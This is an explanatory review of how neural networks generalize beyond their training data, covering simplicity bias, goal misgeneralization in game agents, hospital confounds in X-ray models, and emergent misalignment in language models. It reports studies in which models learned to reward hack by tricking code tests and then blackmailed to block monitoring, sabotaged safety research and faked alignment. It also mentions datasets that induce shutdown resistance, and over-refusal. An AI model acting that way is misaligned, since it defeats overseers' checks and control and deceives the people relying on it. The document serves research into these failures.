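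Another result from Shah and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account. In an artificial dataset, one simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time and several complex features gave it every time. Networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. A Bayesian learner with enough examples would have switched to the more accurate rule. Networks can therefore keep preferring a rule that is quick to learn even when another rule fits the data better, so a developer can't assume that two red clips, or any number from the formula, will be enough.

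A rule like B needs a simple feature to check the color and a complex one to drive. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that networks can learn such combinations. When the simple feature predicted the label for only some groups of pictures, the networks also used the complex features. The paper compares the result to a decision tree with several levels, whereas the extreme cases have only one.

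The best-known claim from this period is that image networks recognize objects by texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image network, trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the ResNet-50 network chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and it chose the shape 81% of the time.

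Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the conflicting pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the textures still contained some color and pieces of outline. People in the original experiment had also answered by clicking on icons showing the shapes of objects, which may have nudged them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes. After the same shuffling, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and a newer network kept 65%.

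The two experiments measure different things, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still perform well without texture. But in both, the features a network relied on depended heavily on its training. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images rely more on color, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The simplicity bias gives a network a starting preference, which the right training data can often change. Networks also readily use color when it is informative, which helps a developer who wants a color test.

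### Skills that share circuits and skills that don't

In Program B, the color test is a separate part that a developer can add without changing the rest. No programmer has divided a real network's calculation into parts, and training that suppresses one skill may also suppress another that depends on the same weights. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that the order in which a network learns two skills can strongly affect whether this happens.

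Small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, were trained on strings of five symbols. In the copy-first task, the answer is the first symbol of the string, so the answer to "jaegm" is "j". In the copy-last task, it is the last symbol, "m". Each input contained four strings with their answers and a fifth string without one. The network could work out which task applied only from the four examples.

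The researchers trained 100 networks on each of two curricula, with a different random seed for each network. The balanced curriculum had equal numbers of both tasks throughout, while the imbalanced one began with 90% copy-last sequences and moved gradually to an equal mixture. All 100 networks from the imbalanced curriculum learned to do both tasks on new strings with at least 90% accuracy, compared with only 22 from the balanced curriculum. The other 78 memorized training sequences and guessed between the first and last symbols on new ones.

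The mixture did not have to change gradually. All five networks trained with a constant 85% of one task succeeded, though they learned more slowly. Starting with copy-first instead of copy-last also worked. With fresh sequences in every round of training, 19 of 20 networks succeeded on the imbalanced curriculum and none of 20 on the balanced one, so a shortage of examples does not explain the balanced group's failure.

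The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. In 90% of the fine-tuning sequences, the correct answer was a special refusal symbol. The other 10% came from the permitted task and kept their usual answers. Networks from both the balanced and imbalanced curricula learned to refuse. Those from the imbalanced curriculum rarely refused the permitted task at any point, but those from the balanced curriculum often refused it early in fine-tuning before recovering. Refusing permitted requests because they resemble forbidden ones is called over-refusal, a familiar problem in chatbots.

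To find the cause, Bruijns and colleagues tested parts of the networks, which were transformers with two layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. They disabled the second layer's attention block by replacing its output with its average, a method called ablation. In a separate test, they gave the network examples that pointed to the wrong task, then replaced one internal signal with its value from a run with the correct examples. If the network then gave the right answer, that signal carried the information about which task to do.

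| Test | Task | Imbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with second attention block disabled | copy-first | 2.06% | 51.9% |
| | copy-last | 99.1% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy recovered through the attention block's "key" signal | copy-first | 81% | 99.8% |
| | copy-last | 39% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy recovered through the feed-forward block | copy-first | 55% | 0.2% |
| | copy-last | 89% | 0.1% |

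In the balanced networks, both tasks depended on the same attention block, and disabling it returned the networks to roughly guessing between the first and last symbols. In the imbalanced networks, disabling the block eliminated the ability to do copy-first but barely affected copy-last. These networks seem to have learned to copy the last symbol by default, with a separate circuit (a group of parts that together do one job) that takes over when the examples require copying the first. This resembles program B, in which a general procedure runs unless a test detects an exception.

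The separation was incomplete. As the table shows, performance on each task in the imbalanced networks could partly recover through the other task's main route. Restoring two of the attention block's signals together recovered copy-last completely, even though the network didn't need that block for copy-last. A network can therefore have a spare route to a skill, so removing one part may not delete the skill.

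Refusal training built on the networks' existing circuits. In the balanced networks, the refusal ran through the attention signal that both tasks shared, which explains why it spread to the permitted task. Bruijns and colleagues compared the networks' internal activity on the two tasks just before fine-tuning. In the balanced networks, the patterns were almost identical, so refusal training had little basis for distinguishing the forbidden task from the permitted one. In the imbalanced networks, the patterns were nearly unrelated. In terms of the earlier calculation, the test that B needs was harder to implement in the balanced networks than in the imbalanced ones.

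The same paper reports a second experiment with invented biographical sentences, many of which broke rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder." Some networks trained on a constant 40% share of rule-breaking sentences, while for others the share rose from 5% to 80%, averaging 40%. All of them then trained only on sentences that followed the rules. Both groups almost never broke a rule when generating text freely, but the networks with the constant 40% share did so more often when a prompt specifically triggered a rule. A network whose share fell from 80% to 5% did as badly as one trained on 80% throughout. The experiment again shows that early training has lasting effects, but it is less direct evidence about separate circuits, because the main difference inside the networks was how strongly rule-following depended on the first layer.

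All of these networks are tiny, with two layers in the copying experiments and four in the main experiment with sentences. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models, which learn many skills at once. Their results give some reason for caution. Across all the settings they tried, networks with more specialized parts had less over-refusal, but the correlation was −0.70 with two layers and only −0.21 with four.

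If the result does carry over, how selectively a developer can suppress a skill depends on how much machinery it shares with the skills worth keeping. Copy-first and copy-last differ in which symbol the network has to find, so separate circuits can specialize in each. Driving a red car and driving a blue car don't differ in this way. A model trained first on blue cars would already be able to drive red ones, so later training on red ones would not push it to develop a second circuit. Bruijns and colleagues suggest monitoring how similar a model's internal activity is on two related tasks, as an early warning that fine-tuning on one will affect the other.

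## Cases in which networks generalized differently from what was intended

If several rules fit the training data, developers usually find out which one a network has learned when something changes that had stayed constant in training. By then, the system may already be in use. The best-documented cases come from video games, hospitals and, since 2025, large language models.

### Agents that kept their skill but not their goal

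The game experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks that are tiny by present standards. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that varied in many ways but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

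An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate can overstate how much it seeks the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, rather than because it was attracted to the coin.

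The original agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In place of the coin, the agent had learned to go right, while the critic, trained on the same levels, had learned to value the wall.

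Another of their experiments is closer to the car example. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Both "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" were consistent with its training.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. Baines and colleagues later used the same share of conflicting examples to change how their ship dispatchers behaved. But small variations in position were not enough in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers let the cheese appear across quite a large region.

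*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of misgeneralization that nobody had deliberately set up. An agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It received a positive reward for visiting the right next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a scripted expert often accompanied the agent, visiting the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappearing partway through. While the expert was present, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the expert" led to the same path.

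In the test, an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert. The agent followed it, repeatedly received negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the problem.

The same agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent when its view was turned upside down. This was a failure of ability, and it did little harm, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. When it followed the anti-expert, the agent pursued the wrong goal, and it reached so many wrong spheres because it could still find its way around obstacles.

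Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Let τ be the path that a system takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over the goals that an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over devices that respond to their surroundings without pursuing any goal. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and

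p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a test of this method on a small grid, one system walked to where the target had been in training. Its path had −log p_agt = 14.1 and −log p_dev = 30, so an agent with a goal was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times more likely than a device to take it. Another system had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its path had −log p_agt = 72 and −log p_dev = 69, which gave a probability of only 0.07 that it was pursuing a goal. The averages quickly become impossible to compute in large environments, so the method is more useful as a definition than as a practical test.

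A network can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are correct, and even without reinforcement learning. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which gave no points but destroyed monsters. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, then let it play for 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem.

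The team also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had learned to ask at least one question rather than exactly two, since it handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly.

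### X-rays from another hospital

An image classifier can depend on the wrong feature just as a game-playing agent can, though it doesn't have a goal in the same sense. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

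The likely reason is that the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, while NIH supplied 80% of those without. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If ties count as half, its AUC is

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

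Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking of this kind. They also showed that a network could tell which of these two institutions a test X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture were a strong clue, but most other parts also revealed the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency ones. The researchers only later discovered that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and that the hospital's archive stored their pictures with inverted colors.

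To test whether the clue caused the gap, the researchers built training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The difference in rates greatly raised the network's score at the two hospitals without improving it in Indiana. It may also have made the network worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

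Training on both hospitals still worked better than training on one. The network trained on both scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for the one trained on NIH alone and 0.756 for the one trained on Mount Sinai alone. But its test score of 0.931 on the combined data overstated how well it would do elsewhere. The hospital was the same kind of misleading clue as the ink marks in D'Amour and colleagues' skin cancer example.

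Performance can also drop on different data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 recognition model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had also supplied its training data, and 0.67 on the second.

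### Language models that changed more than their task

Language models can also generalize a trait along features that are harder to list than colors, positions or hospitals, such as the intention behind a piece of text. In the best-known example, from early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example.

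Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also mentions that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. In the original examples, writing flawed code also meant harming a user who had asked for help, and the model seems to have generalized from the harm.

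*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes later work that produced the same effect with data about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead of code. Researchers can also produce it by training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays fixed. The behavior that spreads depends partly on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

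Researchers have not agreed on why such narrow data have such broad effects. One explanation, similar to the earlier comparison between programs A and B, is that "be harmful" and "be harmful when writing code" both fit the insecure-code examples, but the first rule is simpler. *Follow the Gradient* summarizes research arguing that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, fits the training data with less error, and has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its original training data.

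A second explanation is that the model already contains a harmful persona, and fine-tuning leads the model to adopt it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that seemed to correspond to such a persona. When the researchers removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model without the fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Because they tested both removing and adding the pattern, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

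*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. This explanation has to account for why the same code does much less damage when it is part of a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the question open because researchers have tested each explanation with different data, models and training methods, and their results can't show which is right.

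Harmless traits can spread too. Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names and found that it answered as if it were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the few dozen similar cases published by then.

In these experiments, researchers chose an odd dataset and trained a model on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that broad misalignment can also follow from reward hacking, which happens in ordinary reinforcement learning. A model "reward hacks" when it obtains the reward without doing the task, for example by tricking the tests that check its code. According to the summary of their findings in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), after the models learned to reward hack, they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with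 malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. They also left ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests ran, and hinted at these tricks in the instructions. By the end of training, the models that learned the tricks used them nearly 100% of the time.

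The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. The models that had learned to hack averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misalignment, depending on the run, clearly higher than models trained on the same problems with the tricks blocked. Misalignment began to rise at about the time the models started to hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

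Models whose instructions said that hacking was acceptable learned to hack just as the others did, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked. As with the security course, the meaning of the act affected how the models generalized. A section below covers other remedies that act on the training process.

A commercial model has had a milder version of this problem. Ye and colleagues report that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made it more dishonest. A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, found that the next version was more honest but somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The reviewer guessed that Anthropic had removed some training to avoid the dishonesty. If so, the same data had made the model both more dishonest and better at resisting those instructions,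 and Anthropic had to give up some of that resistance to get rid of the dishonesty.

### Cases that went as hoped

We can't tell from these cases how often generalization goes wrong, because researchers look for and publish surprises, and rarely write a paper about a model that extends a skill the way its developers wanted. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to fail, and that such examples provide little information about how likely failure is in practice.

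*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) looked for successes as well as failures. It tested reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, on 69 combinations of training data and different test data. If people can only check answers to easy questions, they need a reward model trained on those questions to work on hard ones too. A LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. When trained instead on Python programming, the same model chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

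Clymer and colleagues then built tests in which following the instruction conflicted with other features of a good-looking response. The models that had done so well often failed these tests. They preferred disobedient responses when the instruction included an offer of $100 for disobeying, and they preferred correct answers even when the instruction was to give incorrect ones.

The models may have learned to choose the more probable text rather than the response that follows the instruction. On the test examples, the fine-tuned model chose the response that the language model had found more probable before fine-tuning 70% of the time, but chose the right response only 66% of the time. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests, but on average no better on the ones designed to expose mistakes. At least some of the good results therefore depended on the more probable response usually being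 the one that followed the instruction.

*Shallow Beliefs* reports a more recent success. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions, then taught it to reward hack on programming problems. Afterward, the model held those positions, although the problems had nothing to do with them. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues worked in much the same way.

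The same method failed when the documents were meant to break an association the model had already learned. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. A model trained on them said it approved of hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Teaching a model a new association may be much easier than replacing an old one, at least at this scale, and it was not possible to tell from the model's statements whether the replacement had worked.

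### Features the developer had not considered

In each of these failures, the model generalized according to a feature that the developer had not considered, such as the position of the coin, the hospital's equipment or the intention behind a piece of code. Some of these problems were easy to correct once somebody had identified the feature, for example by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels.

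If a developer already knows which trait to look for, its spread can be fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on the kind of input they had trained on with how often they showed it on other kinds. Across five models and various training settings, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate on other inputs) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar inputs).

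The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a persona that appeared in 84% of responses to familiar inputs would appear in 50% of responses to the others. The accuracy of the predictions varied with the model and the domain. For one model with 14 billion weights, training an adapter instead of all the weights changed the slope b by at most 0.13, so adapters did little to keep the persona from spreading.

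How far a trait spreads also depends on the character the model plays during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments in which a model learned to reward hack while playing a character such as "Competitor". The researchers measured, in percentage points, how far the hacking stayed confined to that character. The figure for "Competitor" was 34.6, but it fell to 2.0 when they first trained the character to respond like the model's default persona, meaning the hacking was barely confined to the character.

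Both results help only if the developer knows what to measure. Ye and colleagues tested whether people can work this out by reading the training data. They collected 6,575 small datasets that looked more or less like ordinary training data but made a model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one example, training on everyday questions and answers made a model apologize repeatedly when criticized. The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, so the effects were mostly not specific to one model.

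In the study, 21 machine-learning researchers read examples from some of these datasets and chose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviors, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, but much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When the task was to name the specific behavior a dataset was meant to cause, the model was right 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

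## Drawing the boundary with examples from both sides

A developer who already knows which feature should matter can use contrast examples in the training data to teach the model the intended boundary. For the driving model, the developer would pair clips of blue cars on the road with otherwise similar clips of parked red cars.

### What a red car and a blue car settle

Contrast examples determine the model's behavior on inputs that resemble them. In the two-weight model, a single example of a red car was enough to stop the model from driving any red car. The examples don't determine what a model does with inputs that lie between them or differ from all of them in some other way.

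Suppose color runs along a scale from 0 (pure blue) to 1 (pure red), and the clips show only cars at the two ends. The rule "drive if the color is below t" fits every clip for any t between 0 and 1, so the clips don't determine whether the AI should drive a purple car at 0.5. Once someone labels the purple car, the range left for t is half as wide. Ten labels, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale.

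Red trucks are harder, because the developer has to think to include them. "Red cars stay parked" and "red vehicles stay parked" both fit clips that contain no trucks. Night is a different problem, because a camera picks up little color in the dark and red and blue cars may look the same. Daytime clips don't show what the model should do when it can't tell the color. Ten yes-or-no features, such as color, type of vehicle and daylight, make 1,024 combinations, and contrast examples that vary only the color cover two of them.

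The examples don't always have to cover the whole range. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the trained agent could then collect coins anywhere. When a coin is even slightly away from the wall, getting the coin and going to the end earn different rewards, which may be why a fifth of the level was enough. But in the maze with the cheese, small variations in position had not been enough, so a developer would have to test how much variation a particular task needs.

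### Training methods that use variety

Ordinary training ignores where each example came from. In 2019, two research groups proposed training objectives that use this information. Later comparisons made the methods look much less promising for new conditions, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they show precisely what variety in the data can do.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, used data from several environments, such as different countries or measuring conditions. Their method, IRM for short, looks for a rule that is equally trustworthy in all of them. Let R_e(f) be the average penalty of rule f in environment e. The practical version of IRM minimizes the sum, over all training environments, of

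R_e(f) + λ · [dR_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1]².

The number w multiplies the rule's output, so a larger w makes the rule more confident. If the derivative is zero, the rule already has the right confidence for that environment. The constant λ sets how much having the right confidence counts relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits colored red or green. The task is to say whether a digit is below 5, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Color agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

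To see how the penalty works, take a rule that looks only at color and outputs h for one color and −h for the other. A standard formula, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), turns this output into the probability that the color gives the right label. If color is actually right with probability p, the derivative in the penalty is

h · (σ(h) − p).

The penalty is zero only if σ(h) = p, apart from the useless case h = 0. For a rule that uses color, p is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, so no other value of h makes the penalty zero in both. For a rule that uses the digit's shape, p is 0.75 in both environments, so the penalty is zero at h = ln 3, or about 1.1. Ordinary training leads to the color rule because color predicts the label correctly more often, but with a large enough λ, the shape rule has the lower total loss.

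The ordinary network got 87.4% right in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The IRM network got 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grayscale images got 73.0% in the test environment, and no rule that ignores color could be expected to exceed 75%.

IRM can rule out a color rule only if color's agreement with the label differs between environments. If color had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments, a color rule with σ(h) = 0.8 would have had no penalty either. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the method works for linear models when there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

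The developer in the car example also wants the opposite, a model that relies on color and ignores the city and the weather. In principle, IRM could produce such a model, given data from many cities in which red cars always stay parked and everything else varies. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested a reversed version of Colored MNIST, in which color was the reliable feature, and found that one failure of IRM's practical version was clearest there.

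The other 2019 method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), requires the developer to divide the training data into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimize the error in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over w: max over groups g of R_g(w).

For the driving model, the groups could be blue cars by day, blue cars by night, red cars by day and red cars by night. A model that mishandled only the few red cars at night would have a low average error but score badly on this objective.

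Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Changing the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, and once it does, no group has any training error left to reduce. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair color and the smallest group was blond men, ordinary training and group DRO both got 41.1% of the worst group right. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With this penalty, ordinary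 training favored the larger groups and scored 37.8% on the small one, while group DRO scored 86.7%. A simpler method, which showed the network examples from small groups more often, reached 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group but did no better than ordinary training on a language task.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM and group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of pictures, each time keeping one environment out of training. When they tuned each method's settings on data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out environments, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point, however they tuned the settings. They attributed the strength of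 ordinary training to a larger network, random alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning.

On Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM had a clear lead, 70.2% to 58.5%, only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used data from the held-out environment to choose the settings. Color predicts the labels in the training environments, so choosing settings by accuracy there favors networks that use color. Someone therefore has to know that color is the wrong feature before they can tune IRM to ignore it.

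These results are compatible with the improvement on Waterbirds. Every group in the Waterbirds test also appeared in training, although one had only 56 pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead tested models on environments that were missing from training. Group DRO can make a network give proper weight to a few clips of red cars at night, but the developer still has to supply the clips. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labeled set of them.

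According to *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2025), their comparison led to a new set of methods. The gains have been modest. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages across four image collections of 59.8% for ordinary training of a ResNet-50, 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for a later method called SAGM. Ordinary training of a newer network design also averaged 61.9%.

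*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) reported average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points over ordinary training on three collections when most of the network stayed frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs from one collection, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Larger models do better on such tests, but *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that this success is often an illusion caused by contamination, meaning that the models' huge training sets already contain pictures like those in the test. The pruning paper describes true OOD generalization as an open challenge.

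### Learning several rules and asking which one is right

All of these methods produce one rule. If the examples fit several, a developer could instead train a model to find more than one of them and ask a person to choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a network that has several output layers, or heads, on a shared base. Besides the labeled examples, their method, DivDis, needs unlabeled examples of the conditions in which the model will work. It minimizes

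Σ L(f_i) + λ₁ · Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ · Σ D(f_i),

where L(f_i) is the error of head i on the labeled examples and I(f_i, f_j) is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabeled examples. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The last term, D, stops a head from giving nearly the same answer to everything.

Suppose the labeled examples contain only blue cars, labeled "drive", and empty roads. The unlabeled examples are blue cars, red cars, blue mailboxes and red mailboxes in equal numbers. If one head learns "car" and the other learns "blue", one head's answer on an unlabeled example reveals nothing about the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over disagreement because two heads can disagree on every unlabeled example while using the same feature, if one always gives the opposite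 of the other's answer. The mutual information of that pair would be 1 bit, the maximum for yes-or-no answers.

The method then finds the unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. Here, one might be a red car, and the label "stay parked" would select the "blue" head. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but in some experiments one was enough. When the wrong feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

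The developer's real rule, "drive if it is a car and it is blue", shares about 0.31 bits of information with the rule "drive any car" on the same unlabeled examples, because both rules exclude mailboxes. The penalty therefore favors the pair "car" and "blue" over a pair that includes the developer's rule. A person shown only the "car" and "blue" heads can't choose the rule the developer wants. Asking about a blue mailbox would show that the "blue" head is also wrong, but the developer would then have to add examples and train again.

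*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves more generally that finding rules that disagree doesn't guarantee that any of them will beat random guessing, even with as many different rules as there are new data points. In practice, methods that search for disagreeing rules find ones that suit the network's inductive bias, so a person can choose the right rule only if that bias already favors it. The best choice of network depends on the unlabeled data.

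Stuart Armstrong and colleagues developed a similar method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Armstrong reported a test in which every smiling face in the labeled pictures had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue bar. Color is a much simpler feature than expression, so a network with a simplicity bias would tend to learn the color and ignore the expression. ACE still separated the rule about expression from the rule about the bar. This is encouraging for developers who want a network to learn a feature that is harder than one accidentally correlated with it, though the test involved only two features and a very tidy dataset.

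The same group used ACE on the game with the moved coin. *CoinRun* describes how the agent explored the new levels without receiving any rewards there. It found that its earlier rewards fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and a person then told it which was correct, which takes one bit of information. The standard agent had beaten the baseline by less than 4 percentage points, and Armstrong reported that the ACE agent's lead was more than four times as large. A "prudent" version, which received no answer and pursued both goals, had about twice the standard agent's lead. A similarly prudent driving model would stay parked whenever any plausible rule forbids driving, which is safer but leaves more permitted cars unused.

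### Fish recipes and flawed code

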